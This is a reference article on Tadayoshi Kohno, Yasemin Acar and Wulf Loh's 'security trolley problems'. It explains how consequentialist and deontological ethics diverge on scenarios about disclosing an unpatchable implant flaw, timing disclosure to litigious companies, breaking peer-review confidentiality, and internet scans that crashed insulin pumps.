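# Tadayoshi Kohno on ethics in computer security research and security trolley problems

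## The ethical frameworks and how the dilemmas were built

Computer security researchers look for weaknesses in computing systems before criminals or hostile governments exploit them. They often attack real products, handle other people's data or watch crime as it happens, so they must repeatedly decide what they may do to people who never agreed to take part. In 2023 the computer scientist Tadayoshi Kohno, the security researcher Yasemin Acar and the philosopher Wulf Loh published security trolley problems as a way of arguing about such decisions. These are simplified research scenarios with two options, built so that two major schools of ethics recommend different ones.

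Kohno had faced these decisions in his own work. His website lists a 2003 analysis of the software in real electronic voting machines, a 2008 study of a wireless medical implant, and experiments in 2010 and 2011 that took control of a modern car over cellular and Bluetooth links. He describes the voting and implant studies as the first academic work of their kind. Findings like these push manufacturers and regulators to act, but they also reveal vulnerabilities to attackers and to the patients and drivers who depend on the devices. After 19 years at the University of Washington, he moved in August 2025 to Georgetown University, where he also has a post in the Center for Digital Ethics, according to Georgetown's *Trailblazing Computer Scientist and Educator Yoshi Kohno Joins Georgetown*.

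Kohno has also reviewed the ethics of other people's research. USENIX (2025) lists him as chair of that year's research ethics committee for the USENIX Security Symposium, one of the field's main conferences. The committee reviews submitted papers flagged for ethical concerns. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) lists him and Eleanor Birrell of Pomona College as co-chairs.

### The disagreement behind the paper

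*Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) starts from a situation that the security researchers on the team had encountered several times. A member of a conference's program committee, the group of researchers who review and select papers, flags a submission as possibly unethical, and the committee discusses it but disagrees. Some members are weighing benefits against harms while others are asking whether the study violated anyone's rights, and nobody has noticed that they are answering different questions.

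Before they worked with a philosopher, the security researchers had no vocabulary for analyzing disputes between people who reason from different ethical frameworks. They describe their earlier approach as "we should be good", followed by careful thought and talk with colleagues. They base their view that such differences cause disputes on their experience of committees, and they don't say how often this happens. Two reviewers who both care only about outcomes can also disagree, for instance about how likely a harm was.

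Several computer security studies have led to ethical disputes. Researchers have let their own computers join botnets, which are networks of hijacked machines, to study them. A censorship study may have caused unsuspecting users' browsers to contact blocked websites. Other researchers submitted deliberately flawed code to open source projects to see whether the maintainers would catch it. The open source and research communities both judged this unethical, and the researchers withdrew their paper. They and their institutional review board (IRB), the university body that reviews research on human subjects, had missed that the experiment involved human subjects. IRBs often can check only how a study treats its direct participants, and many European institutions have no formal ethics review of research ideas.

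Kohno and colleagues want to improve how the field discusses moral questions rather than settle cases like these. They decline to say which framework is correct or what "right" means. The paper won a Distinguished Paper Award at USENIX Security.

### The trolley problem

Their scenarios are modeled on a thought experiment by the philosopher Philippa Foot. A runaway trolley will kill five people tied to the track unless an operator diverts it onto a second track, where it will kill one person tied there.

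Philosophers use the trolley problem because both options are bad and thoughtful people disagree about which is worse. In *Computer Security Research, Moral Dilemmas, and Ethical Frameworks*, a short introduction to the longer paper, Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023) note that psychologists have found that answers vary with people's values and sometimes with their culture. Answers can also change with the details, such as if the one person is a child and the five are already close to death, or if the five tied themselves to the track. Changing one detail at a time shows which facts a person's judgement depends on. The security scenarios borrow both this technique and the choice between two options.

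### Consequentialist ethics

Consequentialist ethics judges an action by its results. Any version of it needs an account of what makes an outcome good and a principle for choosing between outcomes. The usual principle is maximisation, which holds that an action is right exactly when no alternative has better consequences. Utilitarianism, the version in the paper, takes the good to be the total well-being of everyone the action affects. It can therefore justify serious harm to one person when the gains to others are larger. In the trolley problem, it supports diverting the trolley so that one person dies instead of five.

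That leaves open what well-being is. Kohno and colleagues use three measures:

- Hedonic utilitarianism counts happiness.
- Preference utilitarianism counts how many people can live by their own preferences.
- Objective list utilitarianism counts goods such as health, wealth and safety, which it treats as good for everyone.

The measures often move together, since better health can make people happier, but they can also conflict. Many people would rather have a short password and skip the software update, but satisfying that preference leaves their computers less secure, which is a loss on the objective list. An analyst can also combine the measures, an approach called pluralistic utilitarianism. Evaluating a scenario under each measure separately is a useful check, because a verdict that holds under all three does not depend on a contested theory of the good life.

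Utilitarians also differ over what to evaluate. Act utilitarians judge each action by its own effects. Rule utilitarians judge it by whether it follows rules that produce the best results overall, so an action that does net harm can still be right. If always telling users about security flaws does more good than any rival rule, a rule utilitarian would tell them even in the rare case where telling does more harm than good, while an act utilitarian would keep quiet. The paper adopts the act version, which it calls "direct action utilitarianism", because its scenarios concern individual situations rather than general rules for the field. This choice sharpens the intended contrast with deontology, since a rule utilitarian could easily agree with a deontologist about promises or consent.

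The last distinction concerns how to judge an action in hindsight. Suppose researchers run a reckless experiment and, by luck, nobody gets hurt. The experiment may have been right if only actual outcomes count, but it was wrong if an action must have been likely to do good at the time.

### Deontological ethics

Deontological ethics starts from duties and the rights that correspond to them. If a person has a right to privacy, others owe it to that person to respect it. Consequentialists also care about harm to that person, but they add it to a total of everyone's harms and benefits. Deontologists think the person still has a claim to privacy even when violating it would improve the total.

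The paper draws on Immanuel Kant, who argues that people are potentially autonomous because they can reason about what to do and so govern their own desires. From this he derives a duty to treat others as "ends and never purely as means", which forbids using people without regard for their own purposes. A researcher who interviews a willing volunteer uses the volunteer as a means to some findings, but not purely as a means, because the volunteer has agreed and can walk away.

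Motive also matters in Kantian ethics, because only an action done out of duty has moral worth. On this view, a researcher who completes an IRB review solely because the university demands it has not performed a moral act. However, motive plays little part in the paper's three main analyses, which focus on whose rights each option would violate.

Kohno and colleagues make duties absolute for the sake of contrast. Killing one person to save five breaks the duty not to kill and is therefore wrong, "no matter what". In their conference slides they add that diverting the trolley would use the one person as a means. This second reason is weaker, because the rescue would work just as well if the side track were empty. The operator has no use for the person on it, and the death is a side effect of the plan. The prohibition therefore rests on the absolute duty. Many deontologists hold instead that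 duties are "pro tanto", or binding unless a more pressing duty outweighs them, and someone with that view could consider it permissible to divert the trolley. Kohno and colleagues mention such duties in a footnote and set them aside.

### The Menlo Report and the other frameworks

Security researchers already had a guide that mixes these two ways of thinking. According to the "Four principles" section of *Bit by Bit*, an online book on social research, the US Department of Homeland Security set up a commission in 2010 after ethical failures by computer security researchers. The resulting report, *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich and Kenneally, 2012), adapts the three principles that the 1979 Belmont Report set out for biomedical and behavioural research, and adds a fourth.

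Respect for persons requires researchers to treat people as able to make their own decisions, which usually means informing them and asking for consent. Beneficence requires researchers to avoid harm and to weigh a study's risks against its benefits. Justice requires them to share the burdens and benefits of research fairly. Respect for law and public interest, the added principle, covers legal compliance and openness about what researchers do. *The Menlo Report* applies these principles to information and communication technology, where a study can affect users of a live system who never enrolled in the study.

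Kohno and colleagues connect respect for persons with deontological ethics and beneficence with consequentialist ethics. That explains why a researcher can follow the Menlo Report conscientiously and still not know what to do. When informing people would hurt them, the two principles conflict, and the researcher needs a rule for which takes priority. The security trolley problems are designed to create this conflict.

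The paper also surveys several other ethical frameworks without applying them to its scenarios. Virtue ethics is concerned with what kind of person one should be, and expects good actions to follow from good character. Discourse ethics relies on an open and equal discussion among everyone concerned, and treats the consensus it approaches as the nearest thing to moral truth. Emancipatory ethics is the paper's umbrella term for critical theory and some forms of feminist and care ethics. It exposes the power structures that keep people from recognising and pursuing their own interests, rather than judging actions.

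### From early drafts to four criteria

The team first wrote dozens of scenarios from the security researchers' memories, hoping to cover every ethical question the field had met. Kohno and colleagues report four faults in these drafts and a criterion that answers each:

- Some drafts came too late. The researchers had already done something questionable, and the committee had to decide what to do with the paper. The final scenarios are early: the person choosing has not yet acted. The scenario on stolen data began as a question for reviewers and became a question for the researchers thinking of using it.
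- Some were open-ended, with a problem and no fixed list of responses. The team found it could spend hours on a single one. The final scenarios are binary, like the operator's choice.
- Some were not dilemmas. A paper had reached the committee because its authors had overlooked something, often by assuming that IRB approval covered every moral question, and both frameworks condemned the oversight. In the final scenarios the frameworks have to disagree.
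- Some were indecisive. Benefits and harms came out roughly equal, and only extensive empirical work could have separated them. The final scenarios are decisive, so each framework gives a clear answer.

To meet the last criterion, the authors adjusted the facts of the scenarios. In the one about a flaw in a medical implant, for example, they set the chance of an attack at zero so that nobody can avoid the moral question by arguing about probabilities. They revised the scenarios from the summer of 2022 into early 2023, testing versions in university seminars and courses and asking other security researchers for comments. They consider this process validation that the scenarios are true dilemmas with decisive answers.

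The criteria also limit what the paper can show. Kohno and colleagues discarded the cases where the frameworks agree, so they cannot use the remaining ones to show how often the frameworks disagree in practice, and they do not try to. Dropping the indecisive drafts also excluded a large class of real disputes, in which people share a framework but disagree about the facts. Kohno and colleagues acknowledge that security researchers seldom know whether an attacker will appear or what that attacker can do, and they leave ethical reasoning under this kind of uncertainty as an open problem for the field.

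### What the authors concede

The authors acknowledge that their scenarios are "based on reality" but not realistic. Real researchers have more than two options. They can consult a regulator or hand the decision to someone else, several people may be deciding at once, and a career may depend on the decision. The three main scenarios remove nearly all of these complications, though some of the additional scenarios restore a few. The two chosen frameworks are mainly Western. The authors encourage security researchers to learn about others, and mention Confucianism, Daoism and Ubuntu, but they do not test whether their dilemmas would also be dilemmas within those traditions.

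The paper also doesn't report data on how people answer. In their introductory article, Kohno and colleagues mention an informal poll on the medical implant dilemma in which "opinions were split", but they give no figures. The paper's companion website links to anonymous online forms where visitors can answer and then see charts of others' choices. The authors warn that one person with several Google accounts could vote several times. Because of this, and because visitors choose whether to take part, the charts are better for starting a class discussion than for measuring opinion. The authors say they are collecting proper data across cultures and communities.

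Kohno and colleagues work out what a strict consequentialist and a strict deontologist would do, though they acknowledge the objection that hardly anyone is purely one or the other. Most people, including modern ethicists, mix the two, as does the Menlo Report. They argue that a strict analysis slows the decision down, makes people reflect, and separates an argument into parts that a reader can accept or reject one at a time. Someone who rejects both verdicts may still come away better able to explain their own. Kohno and colleagues also warn against picking the convenient option first and then looking for the framework that justifies it. They want researchers to consider the ethics before starting, and to accept that sometimes the answer is "no".

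The reply is reasonable as a defence of a teaching tool, though nobody has yet shown that committees who use the vocabulary reach better or faster decisions. The vocabulary helps least with the most common mixed view, which treats rights as weighty but not absolute. A reviewer who holds that view needs to know how much harm would outweigh a right, but the paper's deontologist holds that no amount would.

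## Disclosing a vulnerability: the medical device and Company D

Researchers who find a flaw in a product usually follow coordinated disclosure. They tell whoever can fix it, allow time for a patch, and then publish. They publish last because publication informs attackers as well as users. Security researchers used to call this "responsible disclosure", but Kohno and colleagues note that the older name favours one view of responsible behaviour. The practice works when the maker still exists and will repair the product. In Scenario A the maker has gone bankrupt, and in most of the Company D series the company sues, or may sue, researchers.

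### Scenario A: an implant that nobody can patch

Company A made a wireless implant, the only device of its type, that extends patients' lives by ten years on average. The company went bankrupt through poor financial management, leaving about 85,000 users in the United States, many more abroad, and a surplus of devices that doctors still implant. (The 85,000 figure comes from applying about a tenth of the 1988 American pacemaker rate to today's population.) Researchers then find a software flaw that could seriously harm patients if exploited, and nobody can update the software.

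The researchers know that nobody will ever exploit the flaw, even after publication, and that the security field and the healthcare industry would learn nothing new from it. Doctors are too large a group to keep the news secret, so the researchers must either tell everyone or tell no one.

Unsupported implants do exist, and Kohno and colleagues cite a report on people whose bionic eyes have become obsolete. They suggest that code escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the software, might let others patch a device after its maker closes.

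The argument for silence has five premises:

- Disclosure would lead some patients to refuse the device or have it removed, and they would lose years of life.
- Other patients would keep the device and live in fear of an attack.
- Disclosure would protect nobody, because no attack is coming and no patch is possible.
- Most patients would prefer not to have learned about the flaw.
- The right action is the one with the best consequences.

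The verdict is the same whether well-being is defined as health, happiness or satisfied preferences. By this reference's own rough calculation, if 1% of the US users gave up the device, 850 people would lose up to 8,500 years of life in total, and disclosure would have prevented no deaths.

The argument for disclosure is shorter:

- Patients have a right to informed consent and to make decisions about their own bodies.
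- The researchers have a duty to respect that right.
- Keeping the flaw secret violates it.
- The duty is absolute, so harm to patients cannot outweigh it.

Kohno and colleagues add that this conclusion holds even if most patients would rather not know.

### Harm from the news itself

Data on real devices give some support to the claim that alarming news can lead to deaths. *Experts call for data transparency*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, gives a manufacturer's figures for a defect in 95 heart devices. The defect carried a 0.002% risk of death, while replacing the device as a precaution carried a risk of 0.032% to 0.043%, at least 16 times higher. The defect was a malfunction rather than a security flaw, but a frightened patient who chooses surgery runs a similar risk. In Scenario A, the patient would also lose all of the device's benefit because no substitute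 exists.

Disclosure could also plausibly frighten patients. In a patient survey described by DAIC, a cardiology trade publication, more than half of respondents said they would be very worried by a recall of their own device, but only 16% said they had felt more nervous and anxious since a recent series of recalls. A recalled device may really fail, so a flaw that nobody will exploit should frighten patients less, provided they believe the reassurance. In the version of the scenario that Kohno and colleagues wrote for USENIX, the media exaggerate the danger, which makes the reassurance harder to believe.

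The premise about preferences is weaker. Early work with patients by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) indicates that they want control over how much they hear about security flaws, and that they want to hear about a threat as soon as someone identifies it, even when no fix is available. Scenario A stipulates that most patients would have preferred not to learn of the flaw. But a patient can wish she had never heard bad news and still object to a stranger deciding to keep it from her. A preference utilitarian who counts both wishes no longer has a clear case for silence, though the argument from health is unaffected.

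The harm from disclosure also depends on how people hear about the flaw. When researchers found flaws in Medtronic's implanted defibrillators, the FDA published a notice, *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Affecting Medtronic Implantable Cardiac Devices*. It advised doctors against replacing a device solely because of the flaws, and told them to discuss security risks with patients before implanting a new one. Kohno and colleagues agree that real researchers could prepare the message with healthcare providers. If good advice persuaded nearly everyone to keep the implant, the case for silence would be much weaker.

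### Consent to a risk of zero

Informed consent in medicine requires doctors to share only what is material, which roughly means what a reasonable patient would weigh when deciding. A flaw that nobody will exploit adds nothing to the risk of having the implant. By that standard, a patient who never hears of it can still give informed consent, so not telling the patient violates no right. The two frameworks would then agree, and Scenario A would not be a dilemma. Kohno and colleagues compare the right to informed consent with the warnings in television advertisements for medicines, but those warnings cover side effects that some people will have.

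One could reply that the flaw must be material because some patients would have the device removed if they knew about it. This argument works for a patient who understands that the risk is zero and still doesn't want a flawed, unsupported device in her body. But it fails if she has the device removed because she overestimates the danger, since the news has then left her with a worse understanding of her situation.

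A better reply is that the researchers would be withholding a fact to stop patients from making what the researchers consider a mistake. A Kantian can object to this even if the risk is too small to be material, because it treats patients as people to be managed rather than people who can reason about their own lives. But this objection rests on a broader duty than informed consent, and Kohno and colleagues do not argue for that duty separately.

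Rule utilitarianism, which they set aside, probably favours disclosure too. If researchers generally kept quiet whenever they expected patients to overreact, patients who knew this could no longer take silence as a sign of safety, and might doubt their doctors' reassurances about every implant. Researchers would also sometimes misjudge the chance of an attack. A narrower rule could allow silence only when that chance is exactly zero and no patch is possible. This rule would do little damage because hardly any real case would qualify, but patients could not check whether researchers were following it. Whether rule utilitarianism would still favour disclosure depends on how much trust is at stake, which the paper does not estimate.

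If the risk is small but real, the flaw is material to patients' decisions, and the argument from consent applies again. The argument from health barely changes, because a device that adds ten years of life is still worth keeping unless attacks are very likely. But publication might itself cause attacks, and a deontologist would then have to consider the rights of the patients who were attacked. Kohno and colleagues point out that even attackers who already know about a flaw might feel more comfortable using it once it is public.

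### The 2008 study of a real implant

Kohno had already faced a version of this choice. He was a senior author on *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators* (Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues, 2008), which reports tests on one model of Medtronic defibrillator. The team recorded the device's radio signals and worked out part of its communication protocol. The device sent private data, including the patient's name and diagnosis, without encryption. With their own radio equipment, the researchers could change the settings that determine when the device gives a shock, and could make it give one. They also found evidence that an attacker could drain the battery by keeping the device communicating. They ran these attacks in the laboratory from a few centimetres away and did not try longer distances.

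The team published their findings but left out details that would have let a reader build the attacks. Contrary to the field's usual practice, they also did not describe how an attacker might hurt someone. They proposed a defence or a technical direction for each weakness. One prototype drew its power from incoming radio signals and sounded an alarm when someone communicated with it. They tested it under a centimetre of bacon, with ground beef underneath, to imitate a human body.

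The danger to patients was low but not zero. Halperin and colleagues knew of no patient harmed by an attack on an implant. Kohno later called the risk to patients "extremely low" and said people should think about the next five to ten years, according to Fierce Biotech's *Experts warn of pacemaker hacking threat*. *Improving the Security and Privacy of Implantable Medical Devices* (Maisel and Kohno, 2010) reported that FDA officials expected deliberate harm through a device to be "exceedingly rare" but would not rule it out.

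Most of the expected benefit was to future patients. "We hope our research is a wakeup call for the industry," Kohno said in Electronic Design's *Researchers Hack Into Wireless Defibrillator* (2008). The University of Washington quoted him as saying that a technology's risks need to be understood before it is widely used. Maisel and Kohno used the findings to argue that the FDA should assess security before a device reaches the market, with extra safeguards for life-sustaining devices such as pacemakers. At the time, the FDA had issued no specific security requirements for medical devices.

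None of these reasons for publishing applies in Scenario A, where there is no attack to prevent, no maker to produce a safer model, and no lesson for the industry. Someone who chooses silence in Scenario A can therefore still support the 2008 publication based on its consequences alone.

### Company D: when telling the maker first backfires

In the Company D scenarios, the company can again issue a patch. It has ten million users, who cannot move their retirement savings out of its product. Once attackers have a working attack, they affect 15% of users each month until the patch arrives, and each user risks losing a quarter of those savings. The company needs six months to produce a patch, and attackers need three months after publication to build the attack. If nobody publishes, the researchers estimate from chatter in underground forums that attackers will have it in a year.

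In D1, the base case, Company D takes security seriously and does not sue. If the researchers tell the company privately, the patch is ready six months before the attack. If they publish first, the attack comes three months before the patch.

In D2, Company D sues researchers and ignores flaws until there is an attack or public pressure. Private disclosure would block publication for at least three years, and the company would start work on a patch only when attacks began. The researchers do not fear a lawsuit if they publish first. The scenario has some basis in fact. Kohno and colleagues mention a lawsuit that kept a paper out of USENIX Security in 2013, and the paper appeared in 2015.

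The numbers of users affected in this table are this reference's own calculation, and assume that attackers never hit the same person twice.

| Scenario and choice | Attack ready | Patch ready | Months exposed | Users affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1, tell the company first | Month 12 | Month 6 | 0 | 0 |
| D1, publish first | Month 3 | Month 6 | 3 | 4.5 million |
| D2, tell the company first | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 | 9 million |
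| D2, publish first | Month 3 | Month 6 | 3 | 4.5 million |

Kohno and colleagues say that both frameworks favour telling the company first in D1. They offer D2 to D7 for discussion without giving verdicts, and do not require each scenario to be a dilemma.

An act utilitarian reaches the opposite answer in D2, because publication halves the number of victims. Telling the company privately achieves no more than telling nobody, since the company starts work on a patch at the same time either way.

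A strict deontologist might still hesitate to publish, because publication would give criminals the information they need to rob 4.5 million people. Someone with an absolute duty not to contribute to harm might refuse to do that even to spare a larger number of people. The usual argument that users have a right to know is also weaker here, because users who learn of the flaw cannot move their money.

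### Judging an unknown company

In D3, nobody in the security field has ever reported a flaw to Company D. Other companies in its industry sue researchers and ignore security, but Company D might be different. The researchers must decide whether to assume that it will behave like the rest of its industry or give it the benefit of the doubt.

The table allows a simple estimate, again this reference's own. Let *p* be the probability that Company D is as irresponsible as the company in D2. Private disclosure then affects nobody with probability 1 − *p* and 9 million users with probability *p*, so the expected number is 9*p* million. Publication affects 4.5 million in either case. Private disclosure is better when

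9*p* < 4.5, or *p* < 1/2.

A researcher who cares only about the number of victims should therefore publish first only if Company D is more likely than not to be irresponsible. This threshold depends on nobody being hit twice. If attackers instead hit a random 15% of all users each month, three months of attacks would affect about 3.9 million different people and six months about 6.2 million. The threshold would then rise from 0.5 to about 0.62.

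The threat of a lawsuit matters in D3 because researchers who first report the flaw privately may not be able to publish it later. Normally, they give a company a deadline and can publish if it does nothing. With a company that ignored flaws but never sued, they could report privately, wait a few weeks for signs of work on a patch, and then go public.

Without a publication, the attackers in D4 will need at least a year to have a working attack, and they may never find the flaw. Let *q* be the probability that they eventually attack without a publication. If the researchers stay silent after any lawsuit, private disclosure affects an expected 9*pq* million users and is better when *pq* < 1/2. At *q* = 0.8, the threshold for *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.625. If *q* is below one half, private disclosure is better even when the company is certain to be irresponsible, which reverses the answer in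 D2.

Those figures slightly overstate the case for private disclosure, because the researchers might publish once the lawsuit ends. If the attackers had not appeared by then, publication would expose users for the same three months, but later. Assuming the researchers do publish then, private disclosure is better when *p* is below 1/(1 + *q*), or about 0.56 when *q* = 0.8.

In practice, the researchers have no good way to estimate *q*. They know that attackers keep finding surprising new flaws, but not whether attackers will find this one. If the researchers assume the worst and set *q* to 1, they get the same answer as in D3. They can use the formulas to see how much a disagreement about attackers matters, but not to resolve it.

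### Who pays for disclosure

In D5, the researchers have done an ethics analysis and decided to publish without warning Company D. The day before publication, they learn that the company will now patch flaws as soon as it hears of them, though it will still sue the people who report them. Private disclosure would now protect every user but keep the researchers from publishing for three years. They are tenured professors who don't need the paper, so they would lose little, and an act utilitarian would tell the company. The researchers may resent rewarding a company that sues people for helping it, but 4.5 million users would bear the consequences of their refusal. The paper mentions reporting anonymously or through a coordinating body such as CERT as real-life options. Either might get the flaw patched without a lawsuit.

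In D6, the harm would fall on a PhD student. The research is the last part of her dissertation, and she plans to take a job in industry. If a lawsuit blocks publication, she must either give up the job and spend another one or two years on a new project, or leave without a doctorate. Her department has decided that she should go ahead without warning the company unless her advisor intervenes by the end of the day.

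As many users are at risk as in D5, so a delayed career is unlikely to change an act utilitarian's answer. But the advisor has a particular responsibility to the student, and would be imposing the sacrifice on her rather than making it personally. The advisor is in a similar position to the trolley operator, since doing nothing harms many people and stepping in shifts a smaller harm onto one.

In D7, the company again patches promptly and doesn't sue, but it runs a web service for sharing explicit images of people without their consent. The company operates legally through a loophole, though users who upload the images break the law. An attacker could learn these users' names, email addresses and sharing histories, and use that information however they liked.

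The timetable still favours telling the company first, if the users' interests count as they did in D1. A utilitarian would count harm to the users like harm to anyone else, but would also consider the people in the images, who might benefit if fear of exposure drove users away. A deontologist would have to decide whether people who violate others' privacy keep a full claim to their own. Even someone who thinks they lose that claim has reason for caution, because an account may carry the name and email address of a person who never opened it.

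## Peer review: the confidential submission and the harmful experiment

In the Company D scenarios, the people who found the flaw decide whom to tell. Peer reviewers learn about a flaw or a harmful experiment only because they agreed to judge a paper. They have made promises to the authors, and their decisions affect what other researchers think they can get away with.

### Scenario C: a flaw in a confidential paper

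Researchers submit a paper to a conference about a flaw they have found in a product made by Company C. They write that they will not tell the company until the conference accepts the paper, but they don't say why. A member of the program committee works for Company C. She realises from the paper that an attack could seriously harm millions of users and that a patch will take a long time. But the chairs made every member agree not to discuss submissions with anyone outside the committee, and Company C's leaders accepted this condition when they let her join. She must decide whether to tell her employer.

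Kohno and colleagues know of similar real situations but don't know of any public account of one, so they based the scenario on the security researchers' memories and on conversations with others.

The argument for telling Company C is that the users have far more at stake than the authors. The authors would lose control over the timing, would probably be unhappy, and might find the paper harder to publish. But the company could start on a patch at once and check whether anyone was already exploiting the flaw.

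Scenario C doesn't specify the probability of an attack, but a real conference timetable indicates how long a patch might be delayed. Authors who met USENIX's deadline of August 26, 2025 were due a decision on December 4, 100 days later, and a rejection could mean a longer wait. Suppose the employee's warning brings the patch forward by 100 days, and that there is a 1% chance in that time of an attack reaching five million people. The warning would then spare 50,000 people in expectation, and harm to a few researchers' careers is unlikely to outweigh that.

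Kohno and colleagues do not count the damage that peer review would suffer if the leak were discovered. Authors might stop submitting papers about unpatched flaws, or conferences might stop inviting reviewers from companies. An act utilitarian has to count this damage, and the submitting authors could well become suspicious if Company C suddenly fixed the flaw. Telling the company still seems to have better consequences unless the damage would be large and lasting.

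The argument for silence begins with the employee's promise of confidentiality. Kant tests an action by asking whether everyone could act on its maxim, the general rule behind it, without defeating the rule's purpose. Kohno and colleagues argue that the employee cannot adopt a maxim of breaking confidentiality, because peer review would be impossible if all reviewers did the same. The submission's authors also have a claim to decide when to disclose. The employee may feel a duty to her company, but its leaders gave up any claim to hear about submissions when they agreed to the condition, whereas the users made no such agreement.

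### A narrower maxim and a better rule

The peer review argument rules out a broad maxim, such as breaking confidentiality whenever it seems useful. But the employee could act on a narrower one: keep submissions confidential unless one reveals a danger to millions of people, and then tell only those who can remove it. Peer review could survive if everyone did this. Most papers reveal no such danger, and researchers whose papers do could plan for the exception. Doctors and lawyers keep confidences under rules with exceptions, and people still consult them.

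But the employee made a promise without that exception, and the authors relied on it. If she tells her company, she uses what they told her in confidence for a purpose they had refused. Kant also distinguishes perfect duties, such as keeping promises, from imperfect ones, such as helping others, which leave people some choice about when and how to act. This distinction favours silence, though Kohno and colleagues don't use it. The narrower maxim is therefore a better reason to change the promise before the next conference than to break it at this one.

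Rule utilitarianism would probably also favor confidentiality if the only alternative were to let reviewers leak at their own discretion. Under that alternative, authors would keep their most serious findings away from committees that include company employees, some reviewers would exaggerate dangers to help their employers, and companies with nobody on the committee would get no warning. A third rule, requiring authors to tell the company before they submit, looks better than either because users would be protected without anyone breaking a promise. Kohno and colleagues mention this rule and note that legal threats like those in the Company D scenarios make it harder to justify requiring this in every case.

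The employee could also go to the program chairs, an option the scenario leaves out. This would keep her promise, because the chairs are part of the committee. They could then ask the authors to tell the company immediately. Kohno and colleagues worry that the authors might agree only because they want their paper accepted. They also ask whether a company should get early notice just because it employs a reviewer. Both concerns are reasonable but seem minor next to a danger to millions of people.

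### Scenarios E1 to E9: scans that crash insulin pumps

In the E series, the researchers have already run their experiment. They found a serious flaw in web server software, helped its maintainers release a patch, and wrote a valuable paper. Section 9.3 of the paper describes how they scanned the whole internet every week to count vulnerable machines. A committee member learns from a local hospital that its insulin pumps crashed exactly when each scan ran. The researchers' IRB had ruled that the work was not human subjects research. The researchers did not know that their scans could crash computers, though more testing would have shown them. The committee agrees that the researchers should not have run the scans, and must decide what to do with the paper.

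In E1, the committee can only reject the paper or accept it as it is. E2 adds the option of accepting it without Section 9.3, and E3 adds the option of accepting the full paper with a note about the ethical problem on the first page. Rejecting the paper keeps good work from the field. If the committee removes the section, researchers may learn that they can run harmful experiments as long as they leave out the results. A note is more open, but researchers may conclude that it is the only penalty.

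Conferences have published controversial papers with such notes. Hantke, Dralle, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, interviewed 20 security researchers about conference ethics and found mixed views of the practice. One senior researcher said the notes were meant to show how the committee had reached its decision. Others thought that publishing the papers set a bad precedent even with a note, and that readers would miss the note because authors often share copies online without it.

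From E4 onwards, Kohno and colleagues keep the options from E3 and change the facts about the researchers. They give no verdicts.

| Scenario | What the researchers believed | What they did | Did pumps crash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| E4 | The scans were safe | Tested carefully, asked outside ethics experts to review the plan, and set up a website for complaints | Yes |
| E5 | Some computers might crash | Scanned anyway, to find vulnerable servers and warn their operators | Yes |
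| E6 | Some computers might crash | Scanned anyway, to improve the paper's chances of acceptance | Yes |
| E7 | Some computers might crash | Scanned for the same reason as in E6, but a bug slowed the scans | No |

The pumps crash in both E4 and E6, but only the E6 researchers knew crashes were possible. In E4, only people who work with insulin pumps could have foreseen the problem, and the pumps' operators made mistakes that kept the complaints website from working. E6 and E7 differ only in luck.

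A consequentialist who judges by actual results would condemn the scans in E4 and find little wrong with those in E7, while one who judges by what was likely at the time would conclude the opposite. A deontologist would treat E6 and E7 alike, because in both the researchers put strangers at risk without their consent to get a paper published. Motive matters more here than in Scenarios A to C. The E5 researchers acted from a sense of duty, and many operators patched their servers because of them. But the hospital patients had not agreed to the risk in E5 either, so the good motive does not fully answer the objection about consent.

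The E6 researchers thought a few crashes would be fine because computers crash all the time. This is poor reasoning even for a utilitarian, because the researchers didn't know which machines they might crash, and a few medical devices could account for most of the expected harm.

Whether the scans were wrong is a separate question from what the committee should do. The committee cannot undo the scans, so an act utilitarian reviewer would consider what publication will encourage. Nobody was harmed in E7, but accepting the paper rewards researchers for taking a risk that may harm someone next time. Even a reviewer who cares only about actual results therefore has a reason to treat E7 like E6. Rejecting the paper in E4 would have much less deterrent effect, because the researchers had already taken the precautions a conference would want. Publishing what they now know about the pumps might prevent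 another accident.

E8 is the hardest case for a strict policy of rejection. It has the same facts as E6, except that many operators have ignored the researchers' warnings, and the committee believes that publishing Section 9.3 will finally make them patch. The people Hantke and colleagues interviewed generally thought that conferences should reject even very important results if the methods were unethical. That policy discourages future harm, but in E8 it also fails to protect users who had no part in the experiment. The committee would need to compare the two harms or find another way to get the warning out.

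In E9, the researchers deeply regret the scans once they learn about the crashes. Their regret makes them less likely to repeat the mistake, but other teams will mostly see whether the conference accepted the paper.

### Scenario F: what to do after a rejection

Scenario F follows the researchers from E1 after the committee rejects their paper. They now agree they should not have run the scans but believe the rest of the work is important. Another conference's committee shares no members with the first, and the two will not talk to each other. The researchers can drop the project, resubmit the paper unchanged, resubmit it without Section 9.3, or keep the section and explain what went wrong.

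If the researchers resubmit the paper unchanged, they are relying on the new committee not to notice the harm. The new committee might well miss it, since the first committee discovered it through one member's contacts at a hospital. If the researchers remove the section, they protect their reputation, but other people who scan the internet don't learn about the danger. If they drop the project, the useful findings are lost as well. An honest explanation does the most good, though it may lead to a second rejection.

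None of the four options includes telling the hospitals why their pumps crashed. Telling them would be a priority under both frameworks, because patients depend on those pumps and someone else may scan them.

Authors can benefit from changing conferences in real life too. One of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees had seen one leading conference reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it.

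### The Linux kernel study

In the best-known real case, University of Minnesota researchers submitted deliberately flawed code to open source projects, targeting the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, another leading conference, accepted their paper for 2021 before it was withdrawn. *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, by Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), reports that the researchers were advised during peer review to contact their IRB, which ruled that the study was not human subjects research.

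This is closer to E1 than to E6, because the researchers overlooked an ethical problem rather than ignoring a risk they had identified. In both cases the IRB's ruling gave false reassurance. But the insulin pump patients were bystanders, while the Linux researchers were testing the maintainers' vigilance. The pump committee also caught the problem before publication, whereas the conference accepted the Linux study even though its reviewers had raised the IRB question.

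In 2022, the IEEE symposium and USENIX Security set up research ethics committees. When reviewers flag a paper, one or two committee members question its authors and make a recommendation, and the program chairs make the final decision. Hantke and colleagues' interviewees partly credited the Linux controversy for the committees, and nine mentioned the Linux study when explaining why the field had become more sensitive to ethics. One senior researcher called it only "a catalyst" and pointed to wider changes in society.

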